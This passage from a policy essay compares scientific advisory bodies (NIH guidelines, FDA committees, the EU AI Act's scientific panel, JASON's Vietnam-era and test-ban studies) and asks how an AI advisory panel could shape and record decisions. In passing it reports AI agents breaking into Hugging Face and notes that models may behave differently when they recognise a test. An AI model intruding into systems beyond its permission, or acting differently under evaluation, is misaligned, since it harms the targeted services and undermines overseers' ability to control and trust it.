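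The committee had no power to punish anyone, but NIH used the guidelines when deciding whom to fund. A university that broke them could lose its NIH money, and so could the scientist responsible. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding.

Companies that took no federal research money could legally ignore the guidelines. NIH invited them to comply voluntarily and later set up a procedure for reviewing their plans that protected trade secrets. As far as anyone could tell, most companies complied. They had good reasons to. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to extend the guidelines to industry, and although none passed, a careless company would have made such a law more likely. The companies were also hiring from university laboratories,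 where scientists already followed the guidelines.

Congress had not extended the guidelines to private companies, but some local governments did. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding within the city, regardless of who funded the work. An advisory committee's text can therefore become law in places the committee never advised, if it is precise enough for a legislator to copy.

Biology was an easier case than AI in two respects. Scientists learned the rules in universities before there was much of an industry, whereas AI companies already have their own habits and are more likely to pass them on to universities. NIH also relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience made the experiments look less dangerous, so companies never had to comply voluntarily with strict and expensive rules for long. A condition on grants or public computing time would still reach academic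 researchers and some small developers, but it would hardly affect the companies that build the most capable models.

### How often a regulator follows advice

The FDA, the US drug regulator, does not have to follow the votes of its expert committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the drug committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency did. The FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

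*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. On first approvals, the agency approved the drug after 142 of 147 favourable votes and 20 of 60 unfavourable ones.

These last figures seem to contradict the earlier study, since they show that the FDA was more often lenient than strict when it disagreed with its committees. Timing may explain much of the difference. The FDA can reject a drug its committee liked, then approve it two years later after the company supplies more data. A researcher would count that as a disagreement based on the first decision, but as agreement based on the eventual outcome.

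A high rate of agreement does not prove that the committees influenced the FDA. The agency's staff and the committee read the same trial results, which are often clear. Suppose that 80 of 100 drugs are easy cases, on which any competent reviewer would reach the same answer. Suppose also that the agency ignores the committee on the other 20 and agrees with it half the time by chance. The two will then agree on 90 drugs, slightly more than Daval and colleagues found, even though the advice changed none of the agency's decisions.

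The FDA also writes the questions its committees answer and, for most drugs, chooses whether to hold a meeting. A low rate of agreement could conceal considerable influence if the FDA took only hard cases to its committees, and a high rate would mean very little if it convened them mainly to support decisions it had already made. Agreement rates also cannot show what was lost when meetings were not held, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. A regulator that can choose not to consult a committee can reduce its influence without ever overruling it.

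A committee may also have influence before it votes. A company that expects a public committee to question its evidence has a reason to run a better trial, and the resulting agreement will look as if the committee had nothing to add. Similarly, in the Fermi case, the company promised new tests within five weeks of the committee's letter.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU has gone furthest in connecting outside experts on AI to a regulator with power over companies. Its AI Act of 2024 created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under an implementing regulation of March 2025, the panel has up to 60 members, whom the Commission selects for their expertise and appoints for renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of AI providers, take instructions from no one,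 and declare their interests publicly.

Much of the panel's work is ordinary advice, such as helping the AI Office develop ways of testing models. Unusually, it can also send a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which mainly concern very advanced capabilities. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts behind the alert.

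The alert allows the Commission to act but does not require it to. The Commission informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model itself or classify it as posing systemic risk. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other scientific panel on AI advises an office with comparable powers.

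The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that the draft rules made alerts too hard to issue by requiring a qualified majority of the panel. It argued that a simple majority would be faster, and would be enough because an alert does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk class. This seems right, since a false alarm takes up some of the AI Office's time and causes the company some embarrassment, while missing a real risk could be much more serious. A panel that sent alerts by narrow majorities every month would soon lose the Office's attention, but that gives its members a reason to be selective under any voting rule.

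The Future of Life Institute also wanted the panel's alerts published without the names of the model and its developer, along with a public summary of what the AI Office decided to do about each one. The summaries would have created a duty to answer in public, which the AI Act lacks. If the Office sets an alert aside and nobody outside knows, the panel is in much the same position as the reactor committee in the summer of 1956. Removing the names would give the company limited protection, because so few companies build such models that readers could often guess which one was involved. Delaying publication long enough for the developer to fix the problem might work better.

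The group also wanted the panel to consult industry, academics and civil society before sending an alert. Consulting them would improve a general report but could delay an urgent warning by weeks. The group opposed filling vacancies from a reserve list because people on it might have fallen behind the research. It also asked for at least one expert from each member state, and the Commission largely agreed.

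The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert by late 2026. That is weak evidence about the EU's panel, since the panel is new and a confidential alert might leave no public trace. But at least one event in 2026 was worth considering. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the UN's scientific panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that the UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. The UN panel was able to publish its conclusion within about ten weeks, but no office had to respond. The EU's panel has an office to send its advice to, but it has more difficulty making that advice public.

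The law required every reactor application to go to the reactor committee for review. The European experts, by contrast, have to suspect a problem before they can issue an alert, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. They can ask the Commission to demand documents, but they need to know enough to justify the request. Requiring them to review each new frontier model would give them more work, but finding problems would depend less on luck.

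### The United States in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty.

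Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They are more hopeful about where voluntary arrangements can lead, and point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks being supervised and became binding later. They propose that laboratories start by publishing who can stop a project, then give an outsider that authority by contract, and finally accept a law. This order is plausible, but some voluntary arrangements never become binding. The recombinant DNA guidelines, for example, never became binding on American industry as a whole.

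Several states have passed laws, but most of these laws license or register verifiers (outside organisations that check AI systems) without requiring any company to hire one. Apart from the entry on the accord, the table draws on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | What a developer has to do | What a panel could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 | Define a competent auditor and an adequate audit |
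| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nothing; verifiers can apply for state approval | Advise the state on applicants' methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Nothing; a pilot with up to five verifiers | Help to write the state's risk standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months | Advise the Commerce Department on licensing verifiers |
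| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Nothing enforceable; signatories promised an external auditor | Comment on whatever the companies release |

Of these states, only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit. Its law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the companies but does not name an authority to decide who qualifies, so a developer could choose the least demanding firm that meets the description. A scientific panel could publish a standard for such audits before the first ones are due in 2028. The standard would have no legal force at first, but a state official who doubted an audit could check it against the standard, and legislators could later adopt the standard in an amendment, as Cambridge adopted the NIH guidelines.

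Connecticut rewards companies that pass verification by letting them use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them, so the verification standards could affect how much a developer pays for an accident. Lax standards would help a careless company defend itself. A panel's work on these standards is therefore more valuable than its work on any single model, and companies will lobby over them.

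Who pays for the standards also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations article, responding to plans for an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment, other institutions run the evaluations, and only money from outside the industry fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested". It compares industry funding for those definitions to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. A publicly funded advisory panel could write the definitions. Its independence would matter most in that role, and it would not need the staff or computers to test every model.

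A standard also determines which harms count. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this threshold leaves out the more common harms of AI in workplaces and public services. Where to set the threshold is a political choice, but a panel could at least tell legislators which harms existing tests can detect and which would fall below it.

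### What an AI panel could attach to

A panel would have the most force if its review were compulsory before release, like the review Congress gave the reactor committee. This requires a law that the United States does not yet have. OpenAI and Demis Hassabis have each proposed government or industry testing before release, and a panel could review the test results under either scheme. The developer would then have to answer the panel's questions to its satisfaction within a fixed time. The office in charge could allow the release against the panel's advice, but it would have to publish the advice and its own reply on the same day.

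The panel could not review every important model. Suppose six developers each release four a year, and a proper review takes 100 days of members' time. The 24 reviews would take 2,400 days, but the forty members in the budget above have only 1,200 days a year between them for all their work. The panel could reduce the load by relying on embedded evaluators for the facts, or by skipping models that differ little from ones it has already seen.

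Both the 2025 order and the Harshbarger bill direct the reactor committee to focus on what is novel, and an AI panel would need a similar rule. The bill would let the regulator choose the cases, but an AI panel should choose its own, because the models a regulator or developer would prefer it to skip may be the ones that most need review. A law could require developers to submit a short description of every new frontier model, and the panel would then have ten days to decide whether to review it. The panel would have to publish its reason for each refusal, so that people could judge the decision if an accident followed.

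Until such a law exists, the United States can influence developers only through public money and publicity. Federal agencies could refuse to buy a model for sensitive work unless its developer had answered the panel in writing. A panel could also ask the accord's signatories to let their auditors send it full reports, and publish the names of those that refused. Some would probably agree, since they have already promised to have an auditor and would find it awkward to explain why independent scientists may not read the results.

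## Judging whether advice changed decisions

A government that follows its advisers may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted support for something it already meant to do. The FDA's high rate of agreement with its drug advisory committees is consistent with either explanation. Telling them apart requires knowing what the government intended before the advice arrived, what the advisers said and when, what the government then did differently, and what else could have caused the change. Most accounts of influential advisers describe the advice and the decision but leave out what the government originally intended and what other pressures it faced.

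Influence can also be partial. Without changing a minister's aims, advisers may change how soon she acts or give her an argument that persuades a colleague. This still counts as influence, though it leaves less evidence than a cancelled project.

### Why the record is thin

Aftergood (2006), in *The Secret History of the JASONs*, called JASON's impact "hard to assess". The group does not formally track what happens to its studies, and according to Finkbeiner, most of them disappear into classified programmes or the government's decision-making. Members guess that they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would not have worked, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing which projects the government dropped and why. Sponsors discuss JASON's influence only in generalities, and members are just as discreet. Mary Coakley-Munk, whose husband Walter belonged to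 the group from 1960 until his death in 2019, told the La Jolla Light that she never asked what he was working on.

Sponsors choose which questions to ask, which makes the problem worse. They told Finkbeiner that they don't ask JASON unless they really want the answer, so many of them probably already have doubts. Suppose 20 directors each bring JASON a project they doubt, and ten would have cancelled theirs anyway. JASON criticises all 20 projects, and the directors cancel 14. JASON seems to have stopped 14 projects, but it stopped only four. Directors who are determined to go ahead never ask, so the cases in which independent advice might matter most don't appear in the record.

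### The 1967 report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam

JASON's most famous claim to influence began with a remark at a party in spring 1966. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled in *What is JASON?* (2003) that a senior officer with access to President Johnson suggested it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. Dyson could not tell whether the officer was joking. In an interview with Web of Stories, he identified the officer as General Maxwell Taylor. Taylor may well have been joking, since *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) describes him as more doubtful than other commanders that the United States would need nuclear weapons in Asia.

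Dyson and three other members of JASON decided to study the idea in case the man who suggested it was serious. The work took about three person-months, and their report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), came out the following March. They left out ethics so that military readers would take it seriously. Enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover and offered few good targets, and closing supply routes like the Ho Chi Minh trail would have taken 3,000 weapons a year. But American bases and harbours would have been excellent targets if the Soviet Union or China had given such weapons to the guerrillas. The four concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive military advantage.

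The main witness for the report's influence is Seymour Deitchman, who had managed counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon and worked with JASON that summer. He says in *An Insider's Account* that military planners had often talked about using "a few nukes" to close the Mu Gia pass, where the supply route crossed from North Vietnam into Laos. When he returned to the Pentagon in autumn 1966, he heard no such talk and inferred that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had stopped it.

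POGO repeats Deitchman's statement that the talk stopped after the report but leaves out most of his reservations. Deitchman was writing nearly 40 years later and warned readers about his memory. He could not remember anyone discussing the nuclear study with McNamara. McNamara had cut the briefing short because he had already read the report and wanted to ask about something else. Harold Lewis, JASON's chairman at the time, remembered the meeting as just a lunch and the nuclear study as no big deal. Harold Brown, a former Pentagon research director, was sure he would have remembered a briefing on it. Gordon MacDonald, an executive at the institute that housed JASON, recalled a major effect on McNamara and Johnson. But Dyson remembered no official reaction, and his co-author Steven Weinberg wrote for the Nautilus Institute that he never learned whether the report had any effect.

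McNamara's earlier position is evidence against the study having had a large effect. Tannenwald writes that McNamara had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. In a later interview, McNamara did not remember the study. He said that he and his assistant John McNaughton would not have needed it because they were already totally opposed, but that it could still have been useful. Deitchman suspected that McNamara had encouraged JASON to study the question, but if so, McNamara had already made up his mind.

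Some officials still discussed using nuclear weapons. On 20 May 1967, two months after the date on the report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara that a wider war might involve nuclear weapons in southern China. That September, a White House aide listed seven options, including turning part of North Vietnam into a nuclear wasteland, though he marked that one "virtually unthinkable".

In early 1968, while North Vietnamese troops were besieging the Marine base at Khe Sanh, planners under the Pacific Command drew up a nuclear contingency plan called Fracture Jaw. Milonopoulos reconstructs the episode from declassified messages in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2018). On 1 February, the commander told Washington that planning was "well underway". President Johnson was furious when he learned how far it had gone, and the command shut it down on 12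 February, after rumours had reached the press. Milonopoulos concludes that the pessimistic studies of 1966 and 1967, one of them by the CIA, seem to have done little to discourage the planners.

The report may have helped McNamara silence casual talk at the Pentagon about using nuclear weapons. There is no good evidence that it changed whether the United States used them, because the president and McNamara were already against it before JASON wrote the report. Its clearest documented use came 36 years later, in March 2003, when a senator cited it in a speech against any American first use, days after the Nautilus Institute released the text. The speech was printed in the Congressional Record (2003).

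### The barrier

In 1966, McNamara wanted to ask JASON about an electronic barrier. JASON's members were troubled by the bombing of North Vietnam, which seemed endless and ineffective, and looked for another way to slow the movement of men and supplies to the south. They proposed sensors and minefields along the routes through Laos, with aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected. If the barrier worked, the United States would have less reason to bomb the North.

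McNamara discussed the plan with some of the scientists on Cape Cod on 6 September. Deitchman recalled that they told McNamara it had about a one in twenty chance of success, and that he liked it well enough to take the risk. On 15 September McNamara ordered it built without waiting for the Joint Chiefs to finish considering it.

JASON got a decision in nine days, which few advisers do, but that speed alone overstates its influence because McNamara already wanted a barrier. He had favoured one since the previous December, when a former White House official suggested it to him, and the Joint Chiefs had objected that it would need too many troops and might take four years. JASON influenced the design and timing by offering a version that needed far fewer troops and could be ready within a year.

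The planned construction cost was $1.5 billion, with running costs of another $740 million a year. At a one in twenty chance of success, the construction cost alone was justified only if success was worth more than $30 billion. McNamara may have thought it was, since years of bombing had not produced results. His advisers had been candid about the odds, so it is hard to blame them for his choice.

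The scientists had wanted to reduce the bombing of the North, but it continued into 1968. Work on the ground barrier stopped that October, though the sensors remained in use to find bombing targets for aircraft in Laos. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the system had not met its goals.

The client was less receptive to their separate study of the bombing and the war of attrition. They found the data on enemy casualties and infiltration too uncertain to show whether the strategy was working. Deitchman wrote that McNaughton took this as a failure of the study rather than a reason to rethink the strategy.

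The barrier may have had one good result by accident. Deitchman claimed that Marines at Khe Sanh used its sensors to locate the troops besieging them, and that conventional firepower made nuclear weapons unnecessary there. He had helped arrange the sensors' use, so he was hardly neutral. If he was right, the barrier did more to keep nuclear weapons out of that battle than the report that argued against using them.

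### A test ban and a rail gun

JASON has a stronger claim to have influenced the test ban decision of 1995. The group examined each type of warhead the United States planned to keep and asked whether underground tests of various sizes would add much to confidence in them. The summary, *JASON Nuclear Testing Study* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), is dated 3 August, and the government cleared it for release the next day. On 11 August, President Bill Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small (Clinton, *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, 1995).

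The advice fitted the decision closely. The administration already wanted a treaty, and Clinton had promised in January to press harder for a permanent one. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), his officials had argued for months over testing, and until then the United States had wanted the treaty to allow "hydronuclear" blasts equal to about four pounds of explosive. JASON had studied exactly this issue by asking what tests of a given size would add. An editorial in the same paper, *Inching Toward Global Ban on Nuclear Testing*, described a report by senior nuclear experts, almost certainly JASON's, as powerful support for the president.

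But there were other causes. In remarks collected in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton, 1995), Clinton credited assurances from his energy secretary and the heads of the weapons laboratories that they could maintain the warheads without testing. French plans to test in the South Pacific had also caused an outcry, and the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima had just passed. The secretary may have relied on JASON when she gave her assurance, in which case the two explanations overlap.

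Opponents of the ban also cited JASON. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued against the treaty by citing the group's finding that detecting very small tests would require inspectors on site. In the Senate, supporters of hydronuclear experiments claimed that the study favoured some such experiments, but the study's chairman apparently disagreed (Congressional Record, 1995). Being quoted is therefore poor evidence of influence, since both sides can quote a respected report.

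Finkbeiner writes that the JASON study allowed Clinton to sign the treaty, while the La Jolla Light says that he based his decision on it "in part". The second claim is safer, because JASON probably helped advocates of a complete ban win an argument within the administration but was not the reason the president wanted a treaty.

The rail gun is a simpler case with less evidence. A rail gun uses electric current to fire a projectile along metal rails, and the US Army hoped to mount one on a tank. JASON found that the gun could outrange conventional artillery but that making it small enough would require too many miracles. According to Finkbeiner, the Pentagon's research directorate then cancelled the programme on JASON's advice. This is plausible, because the directorate had the power to cancel it and the finding was purely technical. But Finkbeiner gives no date, cites no document, and doesn't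 describe the directorate's earlier view of the gun, so it may already have been looking for a reason to stop.

POGO describes a similar case, but with Congress as the decision-maker. Peter Zimmerman of the State Department hired JASON to review a proposed hafnium bomb, which its backers said would pack the power of a small atomic bomb into something the size of a hand grenade. The scientists found fatal flaws, and soon afterwards Congress ended the programme, saving at least tens of millions of dollars by Zimmerman's account. He told the story in a 2019 letter defending JASON after the Pentagon had cancelled its contract, so he had a reason to stress its value. Knowing what members of Congress had read would help show whether the review influenced their decision.

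Congress has sometimes left better evidence of whether advice affected its decisions. Finkbeiner reports that Congress occasionally forbids new money for a nuclear stockpile programme until JASON has reviewed it. Such a rule shows that legislators wanted the review, but they may have voted for the programme whatever JASON found.

### Working with the users and drafting the law

Influence is easier to show when advisers work alongside the people who will act on their advice. In January 1935 Britain's Air Ministry convened a small committee under the chemist Henry Tizard to find a defence against bombers. The ministry had asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether a beam could disable an aircraft. He replied that it could not, but that radio waves reflected from an aircraft might reveal its position. On 26 February he and his assistant detected a bomber near Daventry using a BBC transmitter.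 Hugh Dowding, who ran research for the Royal Air Force, then funded the work, and five years later he commanded the fighters that depended on radar.

Tizard also persuaded the air force to hold exercises at Biggin Hill, where pilots learned to intercept bombers using simulated radar reports before a full chain of stations existed. The prior position, the advice and the change are all unusually clear in this case. The RAF had no reliable way of detecting distant bombers, a demonstration showed that one was possible, and the air officer who had seen the results funded it.

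Engineers in Germany and the United States were also developing radar in the 1930s, so Britain would probably have had it eventually without the committee. The committee's more distinctive contribution was getting officers to plan their operations around radar when it still barely worked. An AI panel could do something similar with a hospital regulator or a cyber defence agency, but it would become so involved in the project that someone else would have to judge the results.

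The US National Security Commission on AI, the temporary body that a court required to meet in public, wrote many of its recommendations as draft legislation that a congressional committee could copy into a bill. This saves time for legislators who agree with the advice, and anyone can compare the commission's wording with the law that followed.

As a measure of success, the number of recommendations enacted depends heavily on how one counts. Suppose a commission drafts ten clauses. Congress passes four as written and three after large changes, and it also passes provisions that closely resemble the other three but that legislators were already drafting. A strict count gives four, and a generous one gives ten. If the four clauses passed as written only order officials to produce reports, while the altered ones create new agencies, the strict count leaves out the more significant changes.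 Congress also created the commission because it wanted proposals on AI, so some members must have been looking for clauses to adopt. A convincing count would list each provision, the earlier bills that contained it and the changes that Congress made.

### Whether the advice was right

York thought the 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb was right but had no effect. Advice can also be influential and wrong, so a panel should record the accuracy of its advice separately from its influence. JASON's January 2017 report to the Defense Department on artificial intelligence illustrates the need for a separate record.

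The members recognised that deep learning, the method behind most of today's systems, had advanced quickly. They were much less impressed by artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with the broad abilities of a person. They thought this small field received more attention than its size and success justified, and that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats uninformed. They also warned that deep neural networks were hard to explain, verify and rely on, which is a serious drawback in a weapon.

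Most of this was a fair description of computer science in 2017, but the part about general AI has been a poor guide to the years since. A single model can now write software, answer medical questions and solve difficult mathematics. The rise in FrontierMath scores since early 2025 is hard to reconcile with the view that general AI deserved little attention. People still dispute whether any current system counts as general AI, but a defence department that buys equipment to use for decades needed to know that the possibility was worth planning for. The existential threats remain unproven, but the members of the UN panel, who are well informed, take the possible loss of control over AI seriously.

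JASON's warning about reliability has held up much better than its view of general AI. Developers still struggle to explain why their models behave as they do, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The warning seems to have held up better because JASON's members could examine the weaknesses of existing networks, whereas their view of general AI was partly a report of what other computer scientists believed.

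It is hard to say exactly how wrong they were, because their claim about "disproportionate" attention included no date or probability. If they had given a 5% chance that by 2027 a single model would outperform most graduate students in several unrelated subjects, readers could now score that forecast.

### The international AI reports

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's reports are much newer than JASON's cases, and it is hard to identify a law or agency decision that either has clearly changed. The EU had settled the text of its AI Act before the interim version of the Safety Report appeared in May 2024. The UN panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, too late to affect the law Connecticut passed in May. Illinois's audit law became law in July, so it can hardly have relied on them. The White House accord came later, but the summer's accidents and the companies'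 own proposals are more likely causes.

A favorable mention in a summit declaration would be weak evidence that the Safety Report changed decisions. Governments commissioned the report at one summit, so they could be expected to welcome it at the next, whatever they thought of its contents. Similarly, when diplomats discuss the UN panel's report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, they are following the procedure they agreed on in 2025. It would be more useful to know whether any government arrives with a different position because of the report.

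The best-documented use of the Safety Report so far is by other scientists, on the UN panel. This suggests that the report has affected how experts describe the problem, although the evidence is weaker because some of the panel's members also worked on the report. Ministers may have absorbed the same ideas through their officials without citing anyone. Such influence can be important but is almost impossible to separate from that of everything else officials read.

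Stronger evidence would be a bill whose wording changed after one of the reports came out, with a legislator on record about the reason. It is too early to expect much of this from the UN panel, which is less than a year old. The Safety Report has existed in full since January 2025, so the lack of an obvious example is somewhat more significant for it than for the panel. But the report avoids recommendations, which leaves very little to compare with the text of a law.

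### What a new body could record

A panel can collect most of this evidence itself if it starts with its first study. Historians of the 1967 report had to rely on people's memories of meetings held nearly four decades earlier, and those memories conflicted. The records below would take a few hours per study to keep, and the deadlines are suggestions.

| What to record | When | What it helps to establish |
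|---|---|---|
| The decision the client expects to make, with a probability | Before the study begins | Whether the client changed course |
| Dates of the request, report, reply and decision | As they occur | Whether the advice arrived in time |
| The client's written answer to each finding | Within 60 days | What it accepted, and its reasons |
| Interviews with officials by someone outside the panel | One year later | What else affected the decision |
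| Predictions with a date and a probability | In the report itself | Whether the advice was right |

Every JASON case lacks the first entry, the officials' estimate before the study of how likely they were to continue with the project. If the directorate had put the chance of continuing with the rail gun at 80% and then cancelled it after the study, Finkbeiner's story would be much stronger evidence that the advice changed the decision than if the directorate had written 20%. Officials may not want a record of their doubts about a favourite project, so the panel could keep the estimates sealed until the decision is public, or deposit them with an auditor if the work is classified.

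Written answers need checking because an agency can accept a recommendation and then do nothing. The panel could publish an annual list showing which recommendations the client accepted and which it carried out. Response times should include the wait for publication, which was 135 days for JASON's plutonium summary in 2026. The median response time would be a better measure than the average, which a single report delayed for two years could distort.

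Predictions are easy to score. The Brier score, a common method, subtracts 1 from the probability given to an event if it happened, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave McNamara's barrier a 5% chance of working would have scored 0.0025 when it failed, and someone who gave it 50% would have scored 0.25. Had it worked, the first forecaster would have scored about 0.90. A single result could be luck, but forty members each making ten predictions a year would produce 400 scores, enough to show whether the panel does better than simply forecasting that recent trends will continue.

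A panel with more requests than it can handle, as JASON had in 2011 according to Finkbeiner, could draw lots among the non-urgent ones to decide which to study, then compare what clients did with and without a study. Because both groups would have asked for advice, this would largely remove the problem that clients ask only when they are already open to change. If clients changed course in 40% of the cases the panel studied and 20% of those it did not, the panel would need about 80 cases in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. At 15 studies a year, that would take more than five years.

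None of these numbers should decide the panel's budget on its own. A panel rewarded for having its advice accepted would soon prefer easy questions and agreeable answers. The hydrogen bomb committee would have scored badly because Truman rejected its advice. It would be better to publish acceptance rates beside the forecast scores, with a list of the rejected advice, so readers can see whether the client was right to reject it.
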